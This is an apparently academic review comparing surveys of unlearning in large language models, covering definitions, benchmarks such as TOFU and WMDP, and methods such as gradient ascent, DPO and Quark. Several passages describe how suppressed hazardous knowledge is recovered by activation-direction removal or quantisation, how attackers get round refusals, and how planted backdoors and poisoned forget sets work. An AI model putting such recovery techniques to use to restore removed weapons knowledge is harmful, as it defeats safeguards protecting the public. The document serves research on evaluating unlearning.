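Ren and several co-authors tried to explain these results by comparing a model's internal representations of three groups of questions about invented authors: those it had learned and then unlearned, those it had learned and kept, and those it had never seen. If the model had lost the first group, its representations of those questions should resemble those of the unseen questions. The kept and unseen groups stayed close together, but the unlearned group moved far away from both. The model also became worse at answering an ordinary question when an unlearned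 one was placed next to it. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent turns the forgotten material into a signal that makes the model act ignorant.

The result is persuasive in the case of these authors, whom the model had recently learned about through fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues note that such knowledge is more separate and easier to control than knowledge from pretraining, so the finding may not fully apply to pretraining knowledge. They also warn about attacks that directly adjust the numerical form of the prompt. These attacks are powerful enough to make a model produce facts it never learned, so an answer recovered this way is weak evidence of what the model knew.

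Their taxonomy separates removal from suppression, but it does not separate kinds of content. They suggest that data protection law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Li and colleagues reasoned that hazardous knowledge does need removal, because attackers get around refusals. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that its operator can monitor, but it is a poor safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. Suppression might also satisfy the law if a privacy request only asks for delisting.

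Ren and colleagues do not name a best benchmark. They say that benchmarks differ in control, realism, scalability and robustness. They don't list the target of unlearning among these differences, although the benchmarks they describe include one about invented authors and one about dangerous biology and chemistry.

They ask what a person should submit when requesting that something be forgotten. A concept is often too vague, and texts that users supply will vary in quality and may contain poisoned data that damages the model. They looked for a commercial product that offers unlearning, to see how it handled this, and found none. A real request might therefore not include a forget set, which every benchmark supplies.

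### From texts to capabilities

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these surveys, reviews more than 180 papers. It starts from the familiar definition that an unlearned model should "approximate the behavior of a retrained model". The forget set is a subset of the training data.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish two types of request. A sample-level request is to forget certain text sequences, such as a passage or a question with its answer. An entity-level request is to forget all knowledge associated with an entity, which can be concrete, such as a person or a book, or abstract, such as a bias or a capability.

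This is how a survey about training data comes to include behaviours and hazardous capabilities. It treats a bias as something a model knows about, in the way it knows about a novelist. But a model's gender bias is a tendency to answer in a certain way, and the model could stay just as biased after forgetting every fact about gender bias, such as when researchers first measured it in hiring.

Qiu and colleagues write that researchers usually reduce entity-level requests to sample-level ones. To remove a person, researchers collect or generate texts and questions about that person. To remove a capability, they collect texts that teach it or questions that test it. They then apply the same methods they would use to remove a passage. Qiu and colleagues consider entity requests much harder, because the method must also deal with connections between entities. For example, forgetting a novelist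 should not damage what the model knows about the novelist's home town.

The reduction gives every request the same form, but it drops the definition's condition that the forget set be part of the training data, because a forget set that researchers wrote themselves may not be. Exact deletion might then require no change to the model, as with Liu and colleagues' formula. Qiu and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss security benchmarks, which require the model to erase certain knowledge "regardless of its original presence". This demand makes sense for a weapons capability, which a developer wants the model to lack whatever the source, but it has no meaning as a request to delete data.

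The survey places the WMDP benchmark under both types, which shows that they are not cleanly separate. It first cites WMDP as an example of forgetting particular text sequences for safety. A later section on unlearning "beyond data" cites the same work for requests that target abstract concepts or capabilities, such as unsafe skills. Both descriptions are defensible, because the forget set consists of texts and the unlearning target is a capability.

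After giving the definition, Qiu and colleagues decide against using the retrained model as a direct reference, noting that retraining is costly and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. They extrapolate from the idea of retraining to a simpler goal, that the model "should no longer memorize content from the unlearn set" and should preserve all other content.

The new goal is easier to test, but it differs from the old one when the same fact appears in both the forget set and the retain set. Suppose a developer deletes a newspaper profile that gives a footballer's birthplace, and an encyclopedia article in the retain set gives it too. A retrained model would still know the birthplace, but under the simpler goal the model must both lose it and keep it. Retraining would not settle the matter when the target is a capability, since anything a retrained model still knew about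 growing pathogens would count as a failure. Both reasons for dropping the retrained model are practical, so they wrongly imply that retraining would always be enough if it were feasible.

Qiu and colleagues sort measures of memorisation into ten categories, from word overlap with the original text to the probability of the right answer. Most of these measures suit a passage or a set of facts. A multiple-choice test on hazardous biology instead measures whether the model can pick the right answer, by any mixture of memory and reasoning.

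They also gather 18 benchmarks in one table to help researchers choose. The table shows whether each benchmark's content is real or fictional, whether the model needs fine-tuning first, the data size, the task type and the studies that used it, but not the kind of target. Some studies used benchmarks with different targets: of the 17 that used WMDP, seven also used TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. Researchers can test a single method on both, but good results on each are separate findings, and their average would not describe either one.

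The survey does not rank methods by an overall score, but some of its general comparisons group methods with different targets. For example, Qiu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with a score for each output, generalises to unseen data better than supervised fine-tuning. These reinforcement learning methods include Quark, which lowers toxicity, DeMem, which discourages a model from reproducing known text, and RULE, which rewards refusals about designated data. "Unseen data" means something different for each. For toxicity, it is a new prompt that might provoke an insult. For memorised text, it might be another passage that nobody asked the model to forget, so generalising to it would be a fault.

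Qiu and colleagues write that two ambiguities have led to divergent definitions across the literature and to inconsistent evaluation. One is what counts as a successful answer. Some researchers want the model simply to avoid producing the content, others want it to say "I don't know", and others want the output of a hypothetical retrained model, which may be a particular wrong answer. If a model has unlearned an author and names the wrong city when asked for the author's birthplace, it could satisfy researchers who want the retrained model's output but would fail those who want "I don't know".

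The other ambiguity is what belongs in the forget set. When researchers invent authors, they know every fact about them. Real information is interconnected, so someone has to decide which related facts a request covers. Qiu and colleagues mention one study that used legal criteria to choose which private or copyrighted material a model should forget, and another that drew graphs of the relationships between facts. They write that both approaches still rely on manual analysis of a particular domain and do not generalise.

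## Surveys that define the target as knowledge, capabilities or behaviour

Qiu and colleagues begin with training data and must then broaden their definition to include biases and capabilities. Other surveys begin with the wider target. The abstract of *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2024) lists undesirable knowledge or behaviour as the target, which covers both a memorised address and a habit of insulting people. This definition doesn't require identifying the texts that taught the model either one. Liu and colleagues credit an earlier overview, *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si and colleagues, 2023), with introducing a definition of language model unlearning, and they set out to rethink what such a definition should cover.

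### Influence and capability

Liu and colleagues define unlearning by asking how a developer can "eliminate the influence of specific 'unlearning targets' and remove associated model capabilities" without hurting performance on everything else. They say a task may focus on either aim. Removing the influence of data matters most for protecting intellectual property, while removing capabilities is more useful for safety.

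One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a weight-loss application by the company WW International. The US Federal Trade Commission called for its destruction because the underlying model contained health information taken illegally from children. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and Liu and colleagues suggest unlearning as a less drastic alternative. Unlearning would have to remove the effect of the children's records, but a regulator would presumably not object if the model still gave decent dietary advice it had learned elsewhere. Unlearning instructions for making a weapon would fail if the model could still provide them from another source, because the harm to victims would be the same.

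The definition combines removing the influence of data with removing capabilities, but a method can achieve either one alone. If a developer deletes one chemistry textbook from the training data and retrains, the book's influence is gone, but the model is about as good at chemistry as before because it was trained on many others. If the developer instead makes the model unable to plan one particular synthesis, the textbook may still shape its answers to hundreds of harmless questions. Liu and colleagues call the two aims intertwined, which is fair because models get their capabilities from data, but a given request is usually about one of them.

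They then summarise about twenty studies in a table with a single column for targets. It runs from toxic language through private text and invented authors to knowledge about weapons. Another column gives the tests, both for forgetting and for preserving everything else. These five entries show the range:

| Target | Test of forgetting | Test of preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language, unwanted sentiment, repetition | Prompts that tend to bring these out | Prompts unrelated to the target |
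| Private text | Prompts from a set built for extracting training data | Language understanding tasks |
| Gender and profession bias | Biased prompts | None |
| Invented authors | Questions about those authors | Questions about other authors and general facts |
| Hazardous knowledge | Questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | General knowledge questions and fluency |

The definition easily passes the coverage check, but only because "unlearning targets" can be almost anything. The studies do better than the definition on the evidence check. The test in each row suits its target, and the bias study clearly uses a different measure from the study of private text. But all five tests examine what a model produces, and none measures the influence of any data, which is the first thing developers must eliminate under the definition.

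For some studies, the table also gives the response the researchers wanted from the unlearned model. In four of these, mostly on text classification, they wanted a response close to a retrained model's. Liu and colleagues mark these four with an asterisk to warn that nobody can make this comparison for a large language model, because retraining one costs too much. In the others, the desired response is a refusal, an unbiased sentence, or something irrelevant to the target.

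Liu and colleagues don't score the methods, so they give no ranking to check. They argue that prompting and filtering the input may give weaker unlearning than changing the model's weights, because similar defences in computer security have given a false sense of safety until somebody found a way round them. They also mention a study in which guardrails did about as well as fine-tuning. That result is compatible with their argument, since a filter may be enough for one target and too weak for another.

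### What falls within the scope

The most useful idea in the survey is unlearning scope, which Liu and colleagues adapt from research on editing facts in models. The scope is the set of prompts that unlearning should affect. The model should have forgotten the target when tested on these prompts, and its answers to other prompts should stay consistent with those it gave before. If the target is toxic language, prompts likely to provoke abuse are in scope, and general knowledge questions or harmless conversation are out of scope.

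The difficult examples lie near the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the model with paraphrases of what it should have forgotten, and with questions that require combining two facts. If a model must forget that an invented poet comes from Lisbon, it should also fail to say which country she comes from, but still know that Lisbon is in Portugal. Liu and colleagues also suggest testing closely related material that the model should keep, such as econometrics after unlearning economics. Sometimes it's hard to say whether one fact implies another, and they admit that deciding what to retain is part of the problem.

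Liu and colleagues cite work showing that unlearning from English examples does not guarantee the same result when the prompts are in another language. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the target. If the request concerned one English document, a correct answer in French may not be a failure, because the model may have learned the fact from a French newspaper that nobody asked to delete. If the target was knowledge of nerve agents, answering in French is as much a failure as answering in English.

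For data deletion, comparison with a model retrained without the data settles what should be forgotten, as it did for Shostack's question about Russinovich. A capability has no such reference model, so someone has to define where it begins and ends. Liu and colleagues complain that earlier work often leaves the target's boundary undefined, and this applies much more strongly to capabilities and concepts than to records.

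In their account, the forget set only has to characterise the target and need not belong to the training corpus. It can be a sample of the training data, text extracted from the model, or text written to represent a concept. Because the target is more likely to be a general concept than a list of documents, they want a method to generalise from the forget set to similar samples.

Generalising in this way is right when the target is a concept but wrong when it is a record. In the weight-loss case, suppose that one child's parents ask for her data to be deleted, while the parents of a similar child have given their consent and make no such request. A method that generalised from the first child to the second would forget too much, because a model retrained without the first child's data would still be trained on the second child's.

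Liu and colleagues still treat retraining as the gold standard when they discuss effectiveness in general, but they describe two substitutes. Researchers can add invented people to a model by fine-tuning, so that building a version that never saw some of them takes little compute. Or they can use the model's performance on unseen text from a similar domain to estimate how a retrained model would perform. They add that even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to find the relevant data in the pretraining corpus.

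For toxicity there may be no definite set of documents to find, since Lu and colleagues held the whole corpus responsible to some degree.

Liu and colleagues close by asking researchers to define the scope of unlearning precisely and to check that both data influence and capabilities have been removed. They also propose an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" that would record the parties involved, the data to be unlearned, the evaluation reports and the method details. The card would help, but its entry for data would give developers no obvious place to record a capability, such as planning a cyberattack.

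### Ten kinds of method in one table

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the familiar objective of making predictions worse on the forget set while keeping them good on the retain set. It describes the purpose as removing the influence of "specific information", and elsewhere refers to removing information or behaviours.

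Geng and colleagues separate two kinds of experiment. In fine-tuning-then-unlearning, researchers first teach a model something new, usually invented, and then remove part of it. In direct unlearning, they try to remove something the model learned in pretraining, which they assume came from many places in the corpus. The forget set for direct unlearning may come from the pretraining data or from public sources such as Wikipedia. Geng and colleagues note that safety work mostly uses direct unlearning.

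This division by training stage is nearly a division by target. When researchers have just put the material into the model, they know exactly which texts to delete and can train another copy without them. They can do neither for hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Geng and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their sorting of benchmarks doesn't fit it neatly. They place only two text benchmarks, on weapons knowledge and on famous people, under direct unlearning. They put the Harry Potter test in the other category, although Eldan and Russinovich aimed to remove what a model had learned in pretraining.

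Their main table covers ten families of methods and marks whether each still has problems with preserving the model's usefulness, forgetting properly or running efficiently. Another column labels the cited studies "Privacy & Copyright" or "AI Alignment". Fifteen of the 23 studies have the first label and eight have the second, but each family gets a single set of marks for both labels.

The marks against forgetting look like one judgement repeated. In the text, Geng and colleagues give quite different grounds for them:

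| Family | Problem with forgetting | Label of the cited studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replacement answers | The model can relearn the material from a few samples | Privacy and copyright |
| Representation engineering, which redirects internal activations | Attacks can recover the knowledge | AI alignment |
| Task vectors, which subtract a set of weight changes | Imprecise about where knowledge is | AI alignment |
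| Contrastive decoding, which uses a helper model to adjust the output | Does not remove the knowledge | AI alignment |
| Prompting and filtering | Does not remove the knowledge | Privacy and copyright |
| Gradient ascent | No mark | Privacy and copyright |

The original column doesn't establish that gradient ascent forgets more reliably than representation engineering, because the studies in the table have different targets. The gradient ascent studies concern privacy and copyright, whereas the representation engineering studies concern hazardous knowledge, which other researchers have deliberately attacked. The missing mark for gradient ascent may mean only that fewer people tried to recover the memorised text. Ren and colleagues found that facts about invented authors did come back after gradient ascent when they asked partial questions.

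The reinforcement learning row has a similar problem. It groups Quark with DeMem, as Qiu and colleagues do, and records that both need an accurate reward. But a reward for politeness can fail in different ways from a reward for differing from a known passage, and a DeMem model is also supposed to keep the meaning of the text.

Geng and colleagues distinguish clearly between forgetting and suppression when they discuss evaluation. They cite an experiment on quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and computation. Models unlearned under a requirement to stay useful still showed 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after quantisation to four bits. No training took place in between, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is strong evidence that those methods had removed little of the influence that the survey's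 definition requires unlearning to remove.

They also write that current methods mostly require explicit sequences to delete, but real requests may be broader, such as forgetting everything about an organisation. They list this as future work, although a third of the studies in their table already have a target that no list of sequences could define.

### Forgetting as a tool

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, by Xu, Du and colleagues, who also wrote the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, sorts the field by purpose. Safety forgetting covers privacy, copyright and harmful content. Functional forgetting uses the same techniques to study or improve a model.

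In their strict formal definition, the forget set is a subset of the training corpus, and researchers judge the unlearned model by comparing it with one retrained on the rest. They add that this definition remains ambiguous for language models because, as Thudi and colleagues argued, closeness to a target model doesn't prove that the unlearned model is equivalent to one that never saw the data.

Their own examples of functional forgetting don't fit this definition. One experiment tests whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, played any part in producing that answer. Researchers make the model unlearn one step of the reasoning, using a version of negative preference optimisation, and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have written the step to justify an answer it already had.

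Here the forget set is a sentence of reasoning that the model has just produced. A retrained reference would be of no use, and it doesn't matter whether the sentence came from the training data. The difference between removal and suppression matters a great deal, though. If unlearning only stops the model from writing the step while it still makes the same calculation internally, the answer will stay the same and an important step will look unimportant.

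"Graceful forgetting" is meant to help a model learn a new task. Researchers prompt the model, collect its responses, and estimate how much suppressing each one would help with the new task. They then alternate between training the model on the task and making it unlearn the chosen responses. Success means doing better on the new task, so a model that forgot all the chosen responses but learned no faster would have failed.

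Xu and colleagues add a case study in which they treat unlearning as a cure for overfitting. They applied gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation to several families of open models, using problems from the mathematics dataset NuminaMath-1.5 as the forget set. The Qwen2.5 models then scored better across several tasks, while the others clearly got worse. Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that Qwen2.5 had specialised too heavily in mathematics. Independent evidence gives this some support, since one of the Qwen2.5 models can solve problems from incomplete statements by filling in the missing part, which suggests that it has seen them before.

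Xu and colleagues describe the procedure as removing mathematical training data. But they used one public dataset on models from several families, so they can't have chosen it from each model's training corpus. The result is interesting but provides almost no evidence about deletion. They call it illustrative and say that nobody had previously studied the idea directly.

The safety half of the survey has a smaller version of the mismatch. It discusses at length benchmarks that a language model writes. In one, GPT-4o-mini breaks a subject such as Harry Potter into subtopics and writes long passages about each. In another, the target model generates the material. Such text is not a subset of any training corpus, even if the model learned most of the facts from one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that it remains hard to check whether the generated text matches what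 the model was supposed to forget.

Their table of benchmarks improves on Qiu and colleagues' in one way, by giving harmful content, privacy and copyright separate columns. This separates results on invented authors, which are evidence about privacy, from results on weapons questions, which are not. The labels are still rather loose. The RWKU benchmark is listed under privacy, though its 200 targets are famous people, and information about famous people is not usually private.

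### A contest between methods

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, define the target even more loosely. They write of removing "knowledge or data" in the abstract and "information or behaviors" in the introduction. They distinguish unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning by its focus on selective removal while preserving general performance. This definition does not depend on training data or a retrained model.

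One unusual motive for unlearning is efficiency. Language models are often worse than specialised software at arithmetic, so Lizzo and Heck ask whether a model might be more efficient if it shed some abilities and used outside tools instead. Skills such as long division then become candidates for forgetting, even though they are not dangerous and no one has a right to have them erased.

Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, suits this aim. It trains one layer at a time, with the others frozen, to look for a small set of directions in the model's weights that represent one task. It then identifies which of those directions a similar task also uses and removes only the rest from the weights. They had tested it earlier on reading comprehension, factual questions and mathematical word problems.

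The survey compares UNLEARN with other methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. It plots how much general performance the model keeps, where 1.0 means all of it, and forget quality, which is a p-value from a statistical test of whether two models' answers differ. A p-value below 0.1 means the difference is large enough to notice, which the survey counts as failure.

Gradient ascent and three other older methods failed whether the forget set was 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Negative preference optimisation passed at all three sizes, but its general performance fell sharply as the forget set grew. UNLEARN also passed at all three sizes and kept its performance near 1.0.

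Lizzo and Heck report these results for their own method, in their own survey, on one benchmark. Even if the results hold up, they concern only facts about invented people that researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. They don't show which methods work best for removing arithmetic, or for removing behaviours, which Lizzo and Heck promise in the introduction to cover.

Lizzo and Heck's description of the test also contains a slip that reverses its meaning. They write that forget quality compares the unlearned model with the original one, which knows all the authors. If a high p-value meant similarity to that model, a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. Geng and colleagues describe the test in nearly the same way, as a comparison of the model before and after unlearning in which a smaller difference means more success. Xu and colleagues correctly describe it as a comparison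 with a reference model that learned only the retained authors. The other two surveys presumably used or read the benchmark correctly and worded it badly, but both omit the retrained reference model that makes TOFU a test of data deletion.

The benchmark has 20 questions per author, so 1% of the authors means 40 questions and 10% means 400. Differences are harder to detect in a small sample, so a method can pass at 1% partly because the test is too weak to catch its failure. Lizzo and Heck say that larger forget sets make the task harder, but some of that added difficulty comes from the larger sample of questions.

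They state the limits of methods that leave the model unchanged. An instruction to answer "I cannot answer" on certain topics is, in their words, behavioural and not representational, because the model still encodes the knowledge. They say the same of editing a document store that a model consults while answering, which removes the document but not what the model itself has learned. They leave open the main question of definition, which is whether forgetting should mean that nobody can get a model to reproduce its training data, or should require a formal guarantee.

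### Levels of forgetting

The cybersecurity survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to matching standards of forgetting to targets. It defines unlearning by comparison with a model trained without the forget set, which must be part of the original training data. It then distinguishes three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, traces inside the model are weaker but not gone. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set.

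They ask how far a developer must go for each kind of threat:

| What the model should lose | What an attacker needs | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal data | Some knowledge of the model, such as its architecture | Attenuation |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anything from prompts alone to full access | True forgetting |
| Copyrighted text | Prompts alone | Suppression |
| Hallucinated facts | Ordinary use | Attenuation |
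| A backdoor, planted to trigger bad behaviour | Knowledge of the trigger | True forgetting |

This improves considerably on a single list of targets because it explains why a method could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Shankar and colleagues say that developers should choose a method to suit the threat. They also conclude that no method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting, so none is an adequate defence against the two most serious threats.

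Shankar and colleagues treat true forgetting, the top level of their ladder, as the strongest protection, but it is a standard for deleting data, and the protection it gives depends on what the remaining data teach. It fits backdoors very well, because someone has planted particular examples in the training data and a model trained without them would not respond to the trigger. It fits hazardous knowledge much less well. A retrained model that could still explain how to culture a pathogen, because other texts covered it, would count as having truly forgotten. Conversely, a model that could not be made to help under any attack would meet the safety aim even if it behaved quite unlike the retrained one.

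The evidence the surveys cite for hazardous knowledge tests whether a model still has the capability after unlearning. In one attack, researchers removed certain directions from an unlearned model's internal activations while it was running, without changing its weights. Its score on biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. This convincingly shows that the capability was still there. The researchers did not need a retrained model, and comparing with one would have added little.

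The table's other entries are debatable too. Suppression is enough for copyright if the worry is that someone will get the model to recite a chapter, but a publisher who objects to the book having been in the training data at all would ask for more. Shankar and colleagues say in the text that unlearning is poorly suited to hallucinations, because there is no training example to remove, but they still assign hallucinations a minimum level. Liu and colleagues count reducing hallucinations among the applications of unlearning, because developers can train a model away from specific false answers. They disagree because they define unlearning differently. If unlearning means deleting data, it cannot remove a falsehood that no document contains, but a developer who wants to remove a behaviour can target the false answer itself.

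Shankar and colleagues also grade 13 gradient-based methods, including most of the familiar ones. Twelve reach only behavioural suppression, and the thirteenth, Forgetting-MarI, is "approaching" attenuation. It compares the next words a model would predict after learning both the forget and retain sets with those it would predict after learning the retain set alone, and removes only the difference. If a footballer's birthplace appears in both a deleted newspaper profile and a retained encyclopedia, the method should leave the model's knowledge of the birthplace in place, because the profile added nothing to that knowledge. That is the right behaviour for data deletion, but the wrong one if the overlapping fact is a step in making a weapon.

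One column rates the methods in this family from low to high on resistance to attack, but the published results behind the ratings come from different targets. One method's reported gains are on invented authors, another's are on Harry Potter text, and a third did well on MUSE, a benchmark of copyrighted books and news. A rating of "moderate" is therefore not based on a common test. By the survey's own table of threats, a moderate rating could be more than enough for copyright but useless for weapons.

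Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in unlearning. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so lowering the probability of an answer's exact wording raises the probability of other wordings, including some paraphrases. They present this as a basic limitation of methods that work through the next predicted word. How much it matters depends on the target. It is a serious flaw if the model was supposed to forget a fact, but a paraphrase may be the desired result if a publisher only wanted the model to stop reciting a passage.

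Their coverage is broader than their definition, probably because of how they searched. They looked in four databases for work on large language models that contained some form of the word "unlearn", mostly in the title, and then checked the results by hand for relevance and quality. None of their listed criteria concerns whether a study's forget set came from the training data, so a paper on removing a capability can be included because its researchers called it unlearning.

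### The definitions side by side

Xu and colleagues compare six earlier surveys with their own and give the organising principle of each. One sorts methods by how deeply they modify the model, another follows the stages of a model's life, and Ren and colleagues separate removal from suppression. None of the six is organised by the kind of target, but the stated targets differ a good deal. Several surveys define the target by one rule and choose the studies or benchmarks they include by another.

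| Survey | Date | Stated target | Must the forget set be training data? | Is retraining the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Personal data | No general rule; false statements about a person may have no source text | The starting point is a legal right to erasure |
| Xu | 2024 | The influence of an unlearning dataset | Yes, though some cited studies have no such dataset | Yes in the definition, but not in the goal for approximate unlearning |
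| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | The influence of "unlearning targets" and the associated capabilities | No | A gold standard where researchers can build one |
| Geng and colleagues | 2025 | The influence of specific information; also behaviours | No; public sources will do | Not in the objective |
| Ren and colleagues | 2025 | Data that the model should seem never to have encountered | Implied | Yes, for outputs only |
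| Qiu and colleagues | 2025 | Text sequences, or everything about an entity, including a bias or capability | Yes in the definition, but not in security benchmarks | In the definition, then replaced by a simpler goal |
| Lizzo and Heck | 2026 | Knowledge or data; also behaviours | No | Not in the definition |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | A chosen subset of the training corpus | Yes, though functional uses and generated benchmarks depart from this | Yes, for evaluation |
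| Shankar and colleagues | 2026 | The influence of specific data, including harmful knowledge | Yes in the definition | Yes, for the highest of three levels |

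## Whether refusal training and safety fine-tuning count as unlearning

Shankar and colleagues accept suppression as good enough for some targets, so much more can count as unlearning. Refusal training can already minimise the exact quantity in Liu and colleagues' formula for unlearning. Many chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers call the aim of this work alignment, meaning that a model behaves in line with human values and intentions. A loose definition of unlearning would cover most of this work.

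### What four surveys include

Liu and colleagues describe unlearning as an alternative to RLHF for aligning models, arguing that it is cheaper. RLHF needs good answers, which often means paying people to write them, whereas unlearning needs only bad ones, which users report and testers can provoke. The argument comes from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) by Yao, Xu and Liu, who all also co-wrote the survey.

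In 2023 the three had taken a narrower view of unlearning. They left out Quark, a method for unlearning toxic language, because it needs examples of good output as well as bad. Liu and colleagues include Quark in their table of unlearning studies and describe its technique as "reward-reinforced model fine-tuning". The table also includes Ishibashi and Shimodaira, who fine-tuned a model to answer questions about unwanted facts with replies such as "I don't know".

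This fits badly with the distinction Liu and colleagues make elsewhere between unlearning and model editing. They write that unlearning "does not create new answer mappings", but a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to a question it used to answer has a new answer mapping. By this distinction, Ishibashi and Shimodaira's study would count as editing.

Li, Geng and colleagues list reinforcement learning and preference optimisation as two of ten families of unlearning methods. Their example of preference optimisation trains a model to prefer "I do not know the answer" to its original answer. They rate both families high for keeping the model useful, medium for robust forgetting and high for efficiency, and consider them attractive when developers want few side effects. They rate gradient ascent low for keeping the model useful and high for the other two. Their general objective for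 unlearning is to make the model's predictions worse on the forget set, but a developer can train a model to refuse while barely changing those predictions.

Ren and colleagues list rejection fine-tuning among the methods that suppress knowledge. Gradient ascent makes unwanted text less likely but does not train the model to write anything in its place, whereas rejection fine-tuning trains it to give a fixed reply such as "I don't know". They also describe a method that reuses the model's existing refusal behavior. Researchers record the model's internal activity when it refuses a harmful request or a nonsense question, such as one about the capital of a string of symbols. They then steer its activity on questions about the forgotten material towards the same pattern, so that it responds to them much as it would to a harmful request. Their taxonomy has no entry for reinforcement learning.

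Qiu and colleagues call unlearning "a critical technique for negative alignment", which makes it a part of alignment. They divide alignment into a positive half, which steers models towards helpful responses, usually through RLHF, and a negative half, which prevents undesirable ones. In the same passage, however, they discuss alignment under related topics, whose core objectives they say differ from those of unlearning.

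The methods chapter by Qiu and colleagues makes unlearning even harder to distinguish from safety training, because it includes reinforcement learning methods such as Quark and RULE. RULE rewards refusals and trains on difficult examples close to the boundary of the forget set, so that the model learns where refusing should stop. Qiu and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers can add such methods to an existing RLHF pipeline. To remove harmful values or unsafe skills, they suggest using established alignment techniques with a reward that penalises undesirable output. It is hard to see how this would differ from RLHF focused on harm.

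Unlearning and safety training also use some of the same data. Qiu and colleagues list eight unlearning studies that use PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels and preference judgements. They class it under safety, among the datasets from neighbouring fields. A developer can use its pairs of better and worse answers for alignment, or use only the harmful answers as a forget set.

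### How Quark works

Quark needs an automatic scorer that rates a text for toxicity, say, or for sentiment. As Li, Geng and colleagues describe it, training repeats the same few steps:

1. The model continues a large number of prompts.
2. The scorer rates each continuation.
3. A program sorts the continuations into groups from worst to best and attaches a marker for the group to each one.
4. The model trains on the marked texts in the ordinary way, learning to predict each next token, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

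When the model is in use, the developer gives it the marker for the best group. Li, Geng and colleagues also write that Quark uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the steps they list amount to ordinary language model training on sorted text.

Nothing in this procedure removes toxic language from the weights. The model also trains on the worst group, which is toxic text, under a marker meaning roughly "this is the bad kind". It learns to tell the groups apart and to write the kind that matches the marker. The penalty in step 4 keeps it close to a model that could already write insults. If the target is the habit of insulting people, Quark can succeed completely, because polite output is all that is required. Quark can't be assessed as data deletion, because it has no set of training texts to remove.

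### Preferring a refusal

Preference optimisation works on pairs of replies to the same prompt. In the version for unlearning, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is the original answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the refusal and a the probability that it gives the original answer, with r₀ and a₀ for the same probabilities before training. For one prompt, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the commonest form, is

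log( 1 + [ (a/a₀) / (r/r₀) ]^β )

where β is a positive setting. Some versions divide the loss by β, which does not affect what follows.

The loss depends only on how much the refusal's probability has grown relative to the answer's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a question about a novelist correctly with probability 0.4 and says "I do not know the answer" with probability 0.001. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the refusal to 0.5 and leaves the answer at 0.4, the refusal has become 500 times as likely. With β at 1, the loss is now log(1 + 1/500), about 0.002, so further training can barely reduce it, even though the model still answers correctly four times in ten.

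A small β changes this. With β at 0.1, the same two probabilities give a loss of 0.43. Raising the refusal's probability to 1 would only lower the loss to 0.41, so nearly all further reduction has to come from making the answer less likely. For the loss to reach 0.002, the answer's probability would have to fall by a factor of about 10²⁴. Training would stop long before that, but it would keep lowering the answer's probability well after the model had learned to refuse.

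DPO trains a model towards the refusal and away from the original answer. Negative preference optimisation keeps only the push away from the answer, and plain refusal training keeps only the push towards the refusal. The surveys disagree about whether the method used in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, was DPO or plain refusal training. Li, Geng and colleagues describe training on pairs in which the original answer is the rejected reply. Liu and colleagues write that the method uses "I don't know" replies only as positive examples, which would make it plain refusal training. The difference matters because, of the two, only DPO has a term that acts directly on the original answer.

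A reply can become much less likely while most of the knowledge behind it stays in the model. If the model starts with "I" instead of the first word of the answer, the whole answer becomes much less likely, but each later word may be as easy to predict from the words before it as it was previously.

### Training on bad answers alone

Yao and colleagues list five uses for unlearning: removing harmful responses, erasing copyrighted text, reducing hallucinations, protecting privacy and keeping up with policy changes. They write that these tasks seem different but that "the central technical question is identical", namely how to quickly remove the impact of training samples. They therefore treat all five as one problem of data deletion.

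Yao and colleagues use a forget set of harmful prompts and answers that need not come from the model's training data. They state that they are not trying to match a retrained model. They want the model's replies to differ from the bad answers as much as possible, and they want this to carry over to harmful prompts outside the forget set.

Yao and colleagues treat refusals as outside unlearning because they class declining to answer as a helpful output, which a model can't learn from bad examples alone. The best result they expect from unlearning is an unrelated or nonsensical reply. They argue that developers with little money should prioritize stopping harmful answers, since one harmful answer can lose a company more trust than many good answers earn. On this view, training a model to refuse politely belongs with RLHF, while unlearning only trains it to stop giving harmful answers.

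They tried plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the model was giving each token of those answers a probability of around 1 in 10²⁶. It still gave harmful replies to harmful questions. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered them with nothing but blank space. By then it also failed on ordinary questions, and one reply called Lyndon B. Johnson the 45th president.

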